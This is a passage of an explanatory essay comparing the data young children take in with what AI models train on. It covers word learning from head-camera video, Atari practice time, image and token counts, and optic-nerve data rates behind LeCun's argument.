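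The 81.6% figure depends on the internet-trained vision network. Networks trained only on 9.7 million frames of the children's video supported far less word learning, though they could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The gap remained in tests on frames from children's cameras, where the home-trained networks should have had an advantage. With these methods, 2,441 hours of video can't yet replace the internet images.

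To compare models with children, the researchers converted their corpus into years of waking time. It contains 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances. The recordings average 697 utterances an hour, so the pairs represent about 2,400 hours, or 0.6 years at 4,000 waking hours a year. The researchers think 697 may be too high for a child's whole day, because parents tend to record at talkative times. If the true average were half that, the same pairs would represent 1.2 years.

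On this scale, the models learn faster than children at first. At 12 months, a child has been awake for more hours than the whole corpus contains, but recognises few of the test words. During their second year, children improve much faster than the models do. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored 48%, partly because many of the test items never appeared in the training data.

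The learning curve doesn't simulate a childhood, however. The models trained on the pairs in random order and made repeated passes over them. Each point on the curve shows how much a model learned from a dataset of a given size, and a child can't start again with a larger dataset.

### How many years of video a model needs to recognise objects

Orhan tried to estimate how much video a model would need to recognise objects as well as people do. The two main estimates, two years apart, differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more.

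Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained models on 1,301 hours of video, mostly from head cameras, with some feature films. Orhan tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, allowed five guesses per photograph, and counted 90% correct as human-level. After training on all the video and then seeing 13 labelled photographs from each category, the models scored about 43%. Orhan also trained models on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, then extrapolated accuracy linearly against the logarithm of the hours.

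The table gives the years of video needed to reach 90%. In one training method, temporal classification, a model learned to identify which five-minute episode a frame came from. In the other, DINO, a model learned to produce matching representations of two altered copies of the same frame.

| Labelled photographs available before the test | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet's training set, as in the human test | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
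| 2% | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of them, used to train only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Doubling the number of labelled photographs cut the estimate more than a hundredfold. Orhan considers the last row irrelevant to people because they did not study the whole labelled collection before their test. Even so, the table shows that an estimate in years of video depends heavily on how the researcher tests the model. The statistical uncertainty is also large. For DINO under the strictest test, the 95% interval runs from 30 million to 300 billion years.

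Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, scaled model size and image resolution along with the hours of training data. From 78 models trained on up to 4,971 hours, Orhan projected that 20,000 hours would be enough for human-level recognition, given a model with 2.5 billion parameters and images of 952 by 952 pixels. Both are about four times the largest tried, counting total pixels for the images. The projected score is 93.6% with the 2% of labelled photographs. Under the stricter conditions that people faced, it is only 83.5%, which is below human level.

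Orhan describes 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, which assumes the learner never sleeps. At a young child's 4,000 waking hours a year, it is five years, slightly more than the reference child has had. A harder test, using images that differ in style or quality from ordinary photographs, would require 25 times as much of everything, including about 124,000 hours of video. That is 14 years without sleep, or 31 years at 4,000 hours a year.

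These two studies also show that the amount of data in an hour of video can vary widely. The 2021 study took five frames from each second, for a total of 23 million. The 2023 study used nearly four times as many hours but took only one frame per second, for a total of about 17 million. Each of those frames could contain more than four times as many pixels. If Orhan had kept the model and image sizes at their smallest, the 2023 estimate would again have been at least a million years.

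### Two hours of Atari

Video games make it unusually simple to compare people and machines in hours, because both can play the same game and receive a score. In the best-known example, DeepMind reported in 2015 that its deep Q-network (DQN) had learned 49 Atari games by trial and error from the screen pixels and the score. The network matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2016) compares how much the human tester and DQN practised each game. The tester had practised for about two hours. DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, and had gone back over those frames about eight times on average. The paper distinguishes this game time from the time a computer spends on training.

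They concentrated on Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's level. A later version reached 83%, but its learning curve was slow:

| Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 3.5% (random play gets about 1.5%) |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |

Two of the authors each watched an expert play the game on YouTube for about two minutes and then played it themselves. One scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 within 20 minutes. Both beat the professional's average of 4,335. The trial was informal and had only two players, but the difference between minutes and hundreds of hours of practice is large.

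A reviewer objected that DQN started from scratch, whereas people already know what ice, birds and falling into water are. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point, since people never learn a new task from scratch. But the objection does affect the count, because the two hours cover only a person's practice at Frostbite, while the 924 hours cover all of DQN's experience.

Later researchers limited their programs to the human tester's practice time. The Atari 100k benchmark covers 26 games and allows 400,000 frames of each, which is 111 minutes. Each game's score is scaled so that random play is 0 and the human score is 1. EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), averaged above 1 under that limit. So did BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), and the program in *EfficientZero V2* (2024).

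| Player after about two hours | Average score | Games above the human score | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 1 | – | 4,335 |
| EfficientZero | 1.95 | 14 of 26 | 296 |
| BBF | 2.25 | 12 of 26 | 2,385 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 15 of 26 | 1,136 |

The ratio of nearly 500 to 1 no longer describes how much play machines need for an average Atari game. Across 55 games, BBF with two hours of play roughly matched the performance DQN reached after 256 hours. But a few very high scores pull up the averages. EfficientZero V2 scored 400 on Breakout, where the human tester scored 30.5, and this counts in the average as almost 14 times human level. On Frostbite, all three programs were still well behind the tester.

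Beating the human score on every game has taken far longer. The program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) did so on all 57 games in a larger set, using 390 million frames of each, or about 1,800 hours. Its predecessor had needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play. Not all newer programs beat earlier ones under the two-hour limit. In *NASDAQ* (2026), the average score over the middle half of the results after two hours was 0.42 for the paper's own method and 0.54 for DreamerV3. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses 200 million frames a game in its main experiments.

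General-purpose models start with the prior knowledge that DQN lacked, so an hour of their play is even harder to interpret. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, on 100 games. The best scored 8.5% of the human median. The models couldn't respond in real time, so the researchers paused the game every second while each model chose its next moves. A minute on the game's clock therefore took a model much longer than it took a person.

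### Density, attention and control

An hour can contain many useful moments or almost none. Vong and colleagues estimated that one picture with a direct label taught their model as much as at least seven ordinary examples of people talking. By that measure, an hour with a picture book could teach as much as at least seven hours of background conversation. If only a tenth of the utterances in Frank and colleagues' 2,441 hours were much use for learning object names, those hours contain the equivalent of roughly 240 hours of naming.

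A recording also contains things the child ignored. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, a study that put head cameras on 17 infants during play with their parents, chose 12-month-olds partly because infants of that age can already pick out what matters in a scene. A head camera shows what is in front of a child but not which part she is looking at. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* notes that freely moving infants mostly look towards the middle of the view. The study couldn't check this at home, because wearing an eye tracker without a researcher present would have been unsafe. Parents also decided when to record, so the recorded hours may not be typical.

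Children also influence what they see next. Sam could walk over to a ball, pick it up and hear somebody name it. The model trained on Sam's video benefited from those choices but could not make its own. Richard Held and Alan Hein showed in 1963 how much this can matter. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried another around in a basket. Both saw much the same things for the same number of hours. The walking kittens learned to guide their paws by sight and avoid a drop, but the carried kittens did so only after they could move about freely.

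Georg Ostrovski and colleagues reported in 2021 that when one network played an Atari game and a second trained on the same frames, the second usually played much worse. Hours of watching and hours of doing should therefore have separate totals, even when the images are identical.

Computers can also collect many hours of experience at once. Schwarzer and colleagues note that a person would need tens of thousands of years to play the video game Dota 2 as much as the program OpenAI Five did. OpenAI gathered that experience in months by running many games in parallel. A child experiences her hours one after another, and each can build on the last, as when she hears a new word for a toy she has played with all week.

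That continuity may matter little when current models learn the names of common objects. When Frank and colleagues held the number of frame-and-utterance pairs constant, their model did about as well with data from one or a few children as with data from many. But the model treated each pair as a separate event, so it could not have benefited from the order of a child's days.

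## Counting images, fixations and image tokens

A photograph collection consists of separate images, but a child sees continuously while she is awake. Anyone comparing her with a network trained on photographs must first divide what she sees into images. Several reasonable ways of doing this give totals that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Frames and fixations

At 30 frames a second, a common video rate, the reference child's 57.6 million waking seconds would make about 1.73 billion frames. The rate is a convention of camera design, and a 60-frame camera would double the total even though she would have seen nothing more. Most neighbouring frames are also nearly identical. If she looks at a bowl of porridge for ten seconds, that adds 300 frames to the count.

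Fixations are arguably a more natural unit, because they are part of how the eye moves. In each fixation, the eye rests on one spot for about a third of a second before jumping to another, and it takes in most of its detail during these rests. At three fixations a second, the child makes about 173 million by age four.

A fixation isn't equivalent to a photograph, because people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. They need several fixations to look over a whole photograph, while a network receives it all at once. Fixations are also a poor unit for some kinds of looking, such as when a child's eyes smoothly follow a ball rolling across the floor, with few rests or jumps to count.

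A slower count would add a new image only when the view has changed enough to matter for the question being studied. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, collected 10.8 million frames from head cameras worn by 22 infants. To measure how often faces appeared, they kept one frame from every five seconds, or 72,150 in all. They found the same patterns when they halved that rate as a check, so more than 99% of the frames were unnecessary for their purpose.

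### How few places, faces and objects fill the frames

Much of an infant's visual experience takes place in one home. Jayaraman and colleagues asked parents to record a variety of daily activities, and 84% of the recordings came from inside the infant's home. Outdoor and group settings made up 11%, and car journeys 4%.

Infants also see few different faces. Jayaraman and colleagues estimate that by 11 months an infant has been awake for about 3,100 hours and has had a face in view for about 620 of them. Those 620 hours contain 67 million video frames and 6.7 million fixations, but the recordings showed an average of only about eight different people per infant. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, the three most familiar people account for about 80% of the faces that infants see in their first year.

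Eight is certainly too low for a whole year, since the families recorded only 4.5 hours each on average, though most of the people the recordings missed would probably have appeared rarely. The first-year rate also can't be applied to all four years, because faces fill a smaller share of children's views as they grow. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* reports that home studies generally find this decline between 1 and 24 months.

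Objects follow the same pattern. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) ran an object detector on more than 3 million frames from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months, about one frame per second from 868 hours of video. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated. In the 87 infant mealtimes studied in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, the ten most visible kinds of object each appeared in an average of 83% of meals.

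An infant mostly sees the same few examples of each kind of object. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) tracked individual objects through 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants. On average, the most frequent object in a category, such as the infant's own cup, made up 48% of that category's appearances, and the top three made up 78%. They also describe an earlier diary study by the psychologist Mervis, whose one-year-old son knew "duck" mainly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

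A count of distinct objects would therefore be small. Even if the reference child met ten new objects every day, she would have seen fewer than 15,000 by her fourth birthday. The ImageNet photograph collection has 1.28 million training pictures, mostly of different individual objects. By this measure, ImageNet contains nearly 90 times as much as the child has seen, even though her video frames outnumber its photographs by 1,350 to 1.

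Counting objects overcorrects, because it treats every view of a cup as the same. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a cup looks different upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher, and that two views of one cup can differ more than views of two different cups. Repeated views may also be useful. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found that toddlers' habit of looking at one object for a long time helped a model learn to recognise objects.

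### How many images a vision model trains on

The machine's total is similarly ambiguous, because developers train a network on the same images many times. A typical ImageNet training run makes 90 passes through 1.28 million images, so the total is 1.28 million if we count each image once and about 115 million if we count it on every pass.

Recent datasets are far larger. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model from Meta that learns from images without labels. Frank and colleagues used a smaller version of this model as the visual part of their best word-learning model. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped similar images, then sampled across the groups so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. This left 1.689 billion images, to which they added some smaller collections.

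The main stage of training had a million steps of 4,096 images each, or 4.1 billion presentations. A tenth of the steps used only ImageNet, so the network received each ImageNet picture about 320 times, but most of the others only about twice. It received ten different crops of the picture at each presentation, so counting crops gives a total of 41 billion. Siméoni and colleagues cite a larger total, 86 billion samples, for a rival vision model, Perception Encoder.

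The table compares the child with the numbers of different pictures in the two datasets.

| A new image for the child | Images by age four | Compared with ImageNet (1.28 million) | Compared with DINOv3's main dataset (1.689 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times a second (video frames) | 1.73 billion | 1,350 times as many | about the same |
| 3 times a second (fixations) | 173 million | 135 times as many | 10 times fewer |
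| Every second | 57.6 million | 45 times as many | 29 times fewer |
| Every 8 seconds | 7.2 million | 6 times as many | 235 times fewer |
| Every minute | 960,000 | three-quarters as many | 1,760 times fewer |

The counts in the top row happen to match only because of the camera's frame rate. The two collections are also very different, since one mostly shows a single household and the other was chosen to cover as many subjects as possible.

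The choice of images matters even when the number stays the same. Siméoni and colleagues trained models for 200,000 steps each on different sets of images. On a test of identifying animal and plant species, the model trained on their chosen mixture scored 87.0%, while the one trained on the raw Instagram pool scored 70.1%. Their scores on ImageNet were closer, at 87.2% and 84.8%.

### Children and networks on distorted pictures

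Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) made the most careful attempt to compare children and machines using images as the unit, in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*. They wanted to know why people can recognise objects in badly distorted pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet do poorly at this, but some networks trained on much larger datasets do about as well as adults. If people also have this ability because they have seen so much, young children should be much worse at it than adults.

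The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, along with nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to cut short further processing. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a clock or a truck, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. To keep the younger children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, and let the children stop after any block of 20 pictures.

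Some children saw pictures in which the researchers had turned 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels black or white. Others saw pictures with increasingly scrambled shapes. The researchers ran the same tests on five networks trained on between 1.28 million and 3.6 billion images.

Even the youngest group, aged 4 to 6, did better on distorted pictures than the two networks trained only on ImageNet. These children scored lower than adults overall, mainly because they didn't know some of the categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Relative to each group's score on undistorted pictures, distortion hurt the youngest children only slightly more than it hurt adults.

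To estimate how many images each age group had seen, the researchers multiplied waking time by the rate of fixations. They took the rate from a study of children looking at pictures, in which fixations lasted 390 milliseconds at about age five, or 2.56 a second. An earlier version of the paper, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), gives estimates of 99.4 million waking seconds and 254 million fixations by about age five.

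Because neighbouring fixations often show nearly the same thing, Huber and colleagues also tried slower cuts. They put the five-year-old's total at 85 million for roughly one image a second, 10.6 million for roughly one every eight seconds, and 4.2 million for one a minute. They counted the networks' images in two ways:

| Network | Different images | Images counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million |
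| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

Someone could make either learner look better by picking a high count for one and a low count for the other. Huber and colleagues recommend comparing the networks' total image counts, including repeats, with the child's two highest counts, and the networks' counts of different images with the child's two lowest. This treats repetition roughly the same way for both learners.

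Their conclusion holds for the largest network, SWAG, which scored 0.642 on the more heavily distorted pictures, close to the 0.659 of the 13- to 15-year-olds. Even if every fixation counts as a new image, those teenagers had seen only 779 million images, about a ninth of SWAG's 7.2 billion. Counting fewer images per second would make the gap larger.

The comparison with the ImageNet networks depends much more on how images are counted. ResNeXt's 115 million presentations fall between the five-year-old's 85 million and 254 million, so the two had received about the same amount, and the network was less robust. If only different images are counted, the child had seen at least three times as many as ResNeXt, so her better score could come partly from having more data.

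BiT-M is an exception to the pattern. It was about as robust as a child of six or seven, and it was trained on 14 million different images, which is close to the number a child of that age has seen if we count one image every eight seconds. The paper gives the matching rate as one image a second, but by its own figures the child would have seen over 100 million images at that rate.

The estimates contain two other errors, neither large enough to change the main result. They imply that children are awake nearly 15 hours a day from birth, about a quarter more than the pooled sleep studies suggest. Correcting this would lower every total for the children and make the children look more efficient. The "one a minute" figure is actually the number of fixations divided by 60, which gives a new image every 23 seconds. A true rate of one a minute would give the five-year-old 1.7 million images, still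 more than ImageNet contains.

Huber and colleagues call the calculation a rough estimate and note that it doesn't account for children choosing where to look, seeing things move, and being able to touch what they see. If the brain recombines memories during sleep or imagination, children may also learn from images that no count of fixations includes. The youngest participants were already four, so the study can't separate what children learn in infancy from what they inherited through evolution.

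The networks also relied less on shape than the children did. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the youngest children went by shape in 88% of the answers that matched either one. The most shape-reliant network did so in 57%. Similar scores after different numbers of images therefore don't mean that the children and networks had learned the same thing.

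### How a chatbot turns video into tokens

Tokens seem to offer a way to compare images with text, because a multimodal model turns pictures, sound and words into tokens. A common method is to cut each picture into small squares and have a network turn each square into a list of numbers, which serves as an image token. A 256-by-256-pixel picture contains 256 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The model then processes the image tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens.

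Google's Gemini models ordinarily take one frame from each second of video and skip the rest. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for software developers, gives 258 tokens a frame, or 66 at low resolution. For the reference child, the higher figure gives:

1. 57.6 million seconds × 1 frame a second × 258 tokens = 14.9 billion tokens
2. 30 trillion tokens of text ÷ 14.9 billion = about 2,000

By this count, the training text of a recent LLM is 2,000 times larger than everything the child has seen in four years. In his 2026 slides, LeCun uses the data rate of the optic nerve and estimates that a four-year-old has received slightly more data than an LLM. Both calculations assume 16,000 waking hours, so most of the difference must come from how they encode what the child sees.

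Changing only Gemini's settings shifts the result considerably. Google's *Media resolution*, which covers the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, lists 70 tokens per video frame by default and 280 at high resolution. A still picture can take up to 2,240. Developers can also change the frame rate. The table applies several combinations of these settings to the child, including some that would be too expensive to use in practice.

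| Frames a second | Tokens a frame | Tokens by age four | Text corpus is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 2.0 billion | 15,000 times |
| 1 | 70 (default) | 4.0 billion | 7,400 times |
| 1 | 258 | 14.9 billion | 2,000 times |
| 3, or one a fixation | 280 | 48 billion | 620 times |
| 30 | 280 | 484 billion | 62 times |
| 30 | 2,240 | 3.9 trillion | 8 times |

The ratio varies almost 2,000-fold across the rows, even though the child's experience is the same in each. An encoder would have to produce about 521,000 tokens per waking second to match the text's token count.

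Google chose its settings to balance cost against accuracy on its customers' tasks. It considers 70 tokens a frame enough to recognise and describe most actions, and recommends 280 for reading dense text or small details. In a newer "agentic" mode, the model selects which parts of a video to load to answer a question, and uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. The number of tokens used for a video in this mode therefore depends on the question.

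Sampling one frame a second also leaves out events a child might learn from. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. The frames might show the cup on the table and then in pieces, which is enough to tell that it broke but not to learn how things speed up as they fall. Those missing moments could matter a great deal for LeCun's argument that vision teaches children how the physical world behaves.

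Image tokens and text tokens also differ in size. A text token fits into three bytes, while a square of 16 by 16 colour pixels takes up 768 bytes before the network processes it. Counting each as one token treats them as equal, although the square could show anything from a blank wall to part of a face.

Audio has the same problem. Google uses 25 tokens for each second of audio, whether or not anyone is speaking, which comes to 1.44 billion tokens over the child's 57.6 million seconds. If she hears 48 million words in that time, which is Frank's upper bound, a transcript would take only about 64 million tokens, so the same speech counts for far more tokens as audio than as text.

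The low totals still show how little of a video some tasks require. If a model can describe what is happening in a frame from 70 tokens, it doesn't need most of the pixels for that task. But a network can pick out what matters in a frame only because it has already trained on a great many images. A baby has to learn much of this skill for herself, so 4 billion tokens can't be the amount she needs to learn to see.

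## Counting raw bytes from the eyes

A child's visual input can be measured at the optic nerve, without relying on the camera or chatbot settings that determine frame rates and image tokens. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain, and they carry everything she sees. Multiplying their combined data rate by her waking time gives a total in bytes, the same unit used for the size of a text corpus on disk.

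LeCun has made this comparison in talks since 2024, always with the same steps but not with the same numbers.

### LeCun's calculation in 2024

An early version comes from LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for the Harvard lecture. The steps are:

1. An LLM trains on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes.
2. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much.
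3. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours.
4. Her optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them. Each carries about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes (20 megabytes) a second.
5. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, so she has seen 50 times more data than the LLM.

The inputs give a ratio of 58, which LeCun rounds down. He adds that the child has taken in more data than the LLM after 300 hours, which at 4,000 waking hours a year is before she is a month old.

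A short written version of the calculation, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), contains an error. It multiplies 10<sup>13</sup> tokens by 0.75 words per token and 2 bytes per token to get 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. The 0.75 doesn't belong there, because the 2 bytes already apply to each token. If the text came to 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, the child would have received about 100 times as much data as the model, but the note still gives the ratio as 50.

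### How the ratio fell from 50 to about 1

By September 2025, in slides for a talk at New York University, LeCun (2025) had changed three of the inputs. The corpus was now 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of 3 bytes each, or 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. He now assumed that each nerve fibre carried 1 byte a second instead of 10, so the child's total fell to 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. He still concluded that the child had seen more data than an LLM, but no longer gave a multiple.

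LeCun used the same inputs at Brown University in April 2026. Two months later, in his ETH Zurich talk *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he rounded both totals to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and called them the same amount. The table shows the three changes one at a time.

| Inputs | Text corpus (bytes) | Child's sight (bytes) | Child's total as a multiple of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figures | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 58 |
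| Three times as many tokens | 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 19 |
| Also 3 bytes a token instead of 2 | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 |
| Also 1 byte a second per fibre instead of 10 | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.3 |

The corpus grew 4.5-fold and the nerve's rate fell tenfold, so the ratio fell 45-fold. (LeCun's rounded totals give 1.2 in the last row.) The corpus grew because developers had started using more text, and larger dictionaries that need a third byte for each token. The largest of the three changes, the tenfold fall, is a new estimate for the same nerve, and LeCun's slides cite no source for either rate.

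The ratio is so close to 1 that minor choices determine which learner has received more data. For example, 30 trillion tokens take up about 135 trillion bytes when stored as ordinary English text, and by that count the LLM has received about 17% more than the child.

### How researchers measure a nerve fibre's data rate

A nerve fibre carries information as spikes rather than bytes. Spikes are brief electrical pulses that are all much alike, so the information lies mainly in when they occur. The spikes from the eye come from ganglion cells, the last layer of cells in the retina, each of which has one fibre running to the brain.

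Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information those spikes carry in guinea pigs. They projected short films onto retinas and recorded the ganglion cells, many of them at once with an array of electrodes. The films imitated four kinds of motion: jumps of gaze, the slight jitter of the eye during a fixation, the flow of a scene past a moving animal, and objects moving on their own. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and the researchers showed it 60 to 100 times.

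The repeats let them separate signal from noise. They divided time into 5-millisecond slots and noted whether a cell fired in each. From this they calculated the total entropy, which measures how much a cell's firing varies over the course of the film, and the noise entropy, which measures how much it varies at the same moment of the film from one showing to the next. Subtracting the noise entropy from the total entropy leaves the part of the variation that depends on the film, which is the cell's information rate.

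Take a cell that fires four times a second. The chance of a spike in any one slot is 4 × 0.005, or 0.02. If the spikes were independent of one another and perfectly repeatable, the cell would transmit as much as it can at that firing rate:

1. Bits per slot: 0.02 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.98) = 0.141
2. Bits per second: 0.141 × 200 slots = 28

On average, the total entropy of real cells was 91% of the maximum and their noise entropy was 65%, leaving 26% as information. For this cell, that is about 7 bits a second, or slightly less than one byte.

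Koch and colleagues found average rates of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The rates hardly differed between films. To get a figure for the whole nerve, the researchers estimated how many cells of each type a guinea pig has. The type with the highest rate, for example, has about 6,000 cells sending 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 bits a second. All 100,000 fibres together send about 875,000 bits a second. The cells that fire more slowly send 64% of this, because there are so many of them.

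A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second for each eye. Each fibre carries an average of 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes, a second. That is very close to the 1 byte a second LeCun now uses, so that rate has good experimental support, though he doesn't cite any.

The measurement has several weaknesses, however. Koch and colleagues treated every fibre as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so the sum counts some information more than once. They had no type-specific rates for about 30% of the fibres and assigned each of those 9 bits a second. They also scaled their estimate up to humans by fibre count alone, although the human retina has a small central area of very sharp vision that guinea pigs lack. LeCun applies the same rate from birth, when a baby's sight is much blurrier than an adult's.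 Any of these could easily cause an error larger than a lead of 20 or 30%.

### Peak rates and the cells that detect light

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at Caltech, estimated the eye's data rate to contrast it with the roughly 10 bits a second they estimate for human behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike. They present the result, 100 million bits a second for one optic nerve, as an upper limit.

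Their figure is ten times that of Koch and colleagues almost entirely because it assumes a higher firing rate. Both groups estimate about 2 bits per spike. But ganglion cells average 50 spikes a second only under particularly strong stimulation, and the guinea pig cells averaged 3 to 8 during the films. The true limit may also be lower than 100 million bits a second, because each spike carries less information when a cell fires faster. Using Koch and colleagues' method and the 30% efficiency they use for such estimates, a cell firing 50 spikes a second would carry about 49 bits a second, not 100.

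LeCun's 2024 rate of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second is close to Zheng and Meister's limit. His later rate is close to what Koch and colleagues measured with natural scenes. The later rate is better for a child's ordinary day, because her optic nerves don't run near their limit for 16,000 hours.

Confusing bits with bytes could also produce a nearly tenfold difference. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the eye's output while working out how much computing a robot would need to see. His *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) describes each fibre as signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina as processing about ten images a second, each with a million points. That makes 10 million signals a second from each eye, which matches the estimate from guinea pigs if each signal is one bit, and LeCun's 2024 rate exactly if each is one byte.

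The data rate is far higher before the signal reaches the optic nerve. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the light-sensitive cells used for colour and daylight vision. Zheng and Meister calculate that a cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits (200 megabytes) a second, about the same rate as uncompressed high-definition video. This figure excludes the rods, the far more numerous cells used in dim light. Other cells in the retina then condense the signal, so the optic nerve carries less than a tenth as much.

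Both figures for the nerve exclude noise, so neither is strictly a count of raw bytes. Storing whether a fibre spiked in each 5-millisecond slot would take 200 bits a second for each fibre, or 25 megabytes a second for each eye. The table gives the four-year total at each measuring point.

| What to count | Bytes a second, one eye | Four years, one eye | Four years, two eyes | Two eyes as a multiple of 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text |
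|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 260 |
| Nerve, every 5-millisecond slot | 25 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 |
| Nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 12.5 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 16 |
| Nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 10 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 |
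| Nerve, natural scenes (Koch and colleagues, scaled up) | 1.25 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.6 |
| Nerve, LeCun in 2025 and 2026 | 1 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.3 |

In the last two rows, counting one eye instead of two puts the LLM ahead. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, which is a reason to count only one. But a raw count includes repetition everywhere else, so leaving out an eye for that reason would be inconsistent.

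Whether data is counted at the cones or at the optic nerve makes a much bigger difference. In the online discussion *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, one estimate put a 30-year-old's training data at the equivalent of about 32,000 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for GPT-4. A commenter objected that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve.

That objection seems right if the total is meant to be training data. Developers filter web pages before training an LLM, and nobody counts the rejected pages as part of its corpus. The retina also removes most of the signal before it reaches the rest of the brain, which can't learn from what never arrives. Counting the child's data at the cones and the machine's data after filtering would inflate the child's total relative to the machine's by a factor of 100 or more.

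### The break-even rate

Because the nerve's data rate is so uncertain, it helps to run the calculation backwards and find the rate at which the two learners would have received equal amounts. For a corpus of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes:

1. 10<sup>14</sup> bytes ÷ 57.6 million waking seconds = 1.7 million bytes a second from both eyes
2. 1.7 million bytes ÷ 2 million fibres = 0.87 bytes, or 6.9 bits, a second for each fibre

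If the true rate is higher than this, the child has received more than the LLM. The same division works for any corpus.

| Corpus | Size in bytes | Break-even rate, both eyes | Break-even rate per fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, at 2 bytes a token | 10<sup>12</sup> | 17,000 bytes a second | 0.07 bits a second |
| LeCun's 2024 corpus | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 350,000 | 1.4 |
| LeCun's 2025 corpus | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.6 million | 6.3 |
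| Round figure | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.7 million | 6.9 |
| 30 trillion tokens as English text | 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.3 million | 9.4 |

The child has clearly received more data than GPT-3, and this would be true even if the average of 8.75 bits per second per fibre were a hundred times too high. At 8.75 bits, she has also received about six times as much data as LeCun's 2024 corpus contains. For recent corpora, though, the rate at which the child and the model would have received equal amounts falls within the 6 to 13 bits per second that Koch and colleagues measured for different types of cell, so we can't tell from this evidence which has received more.

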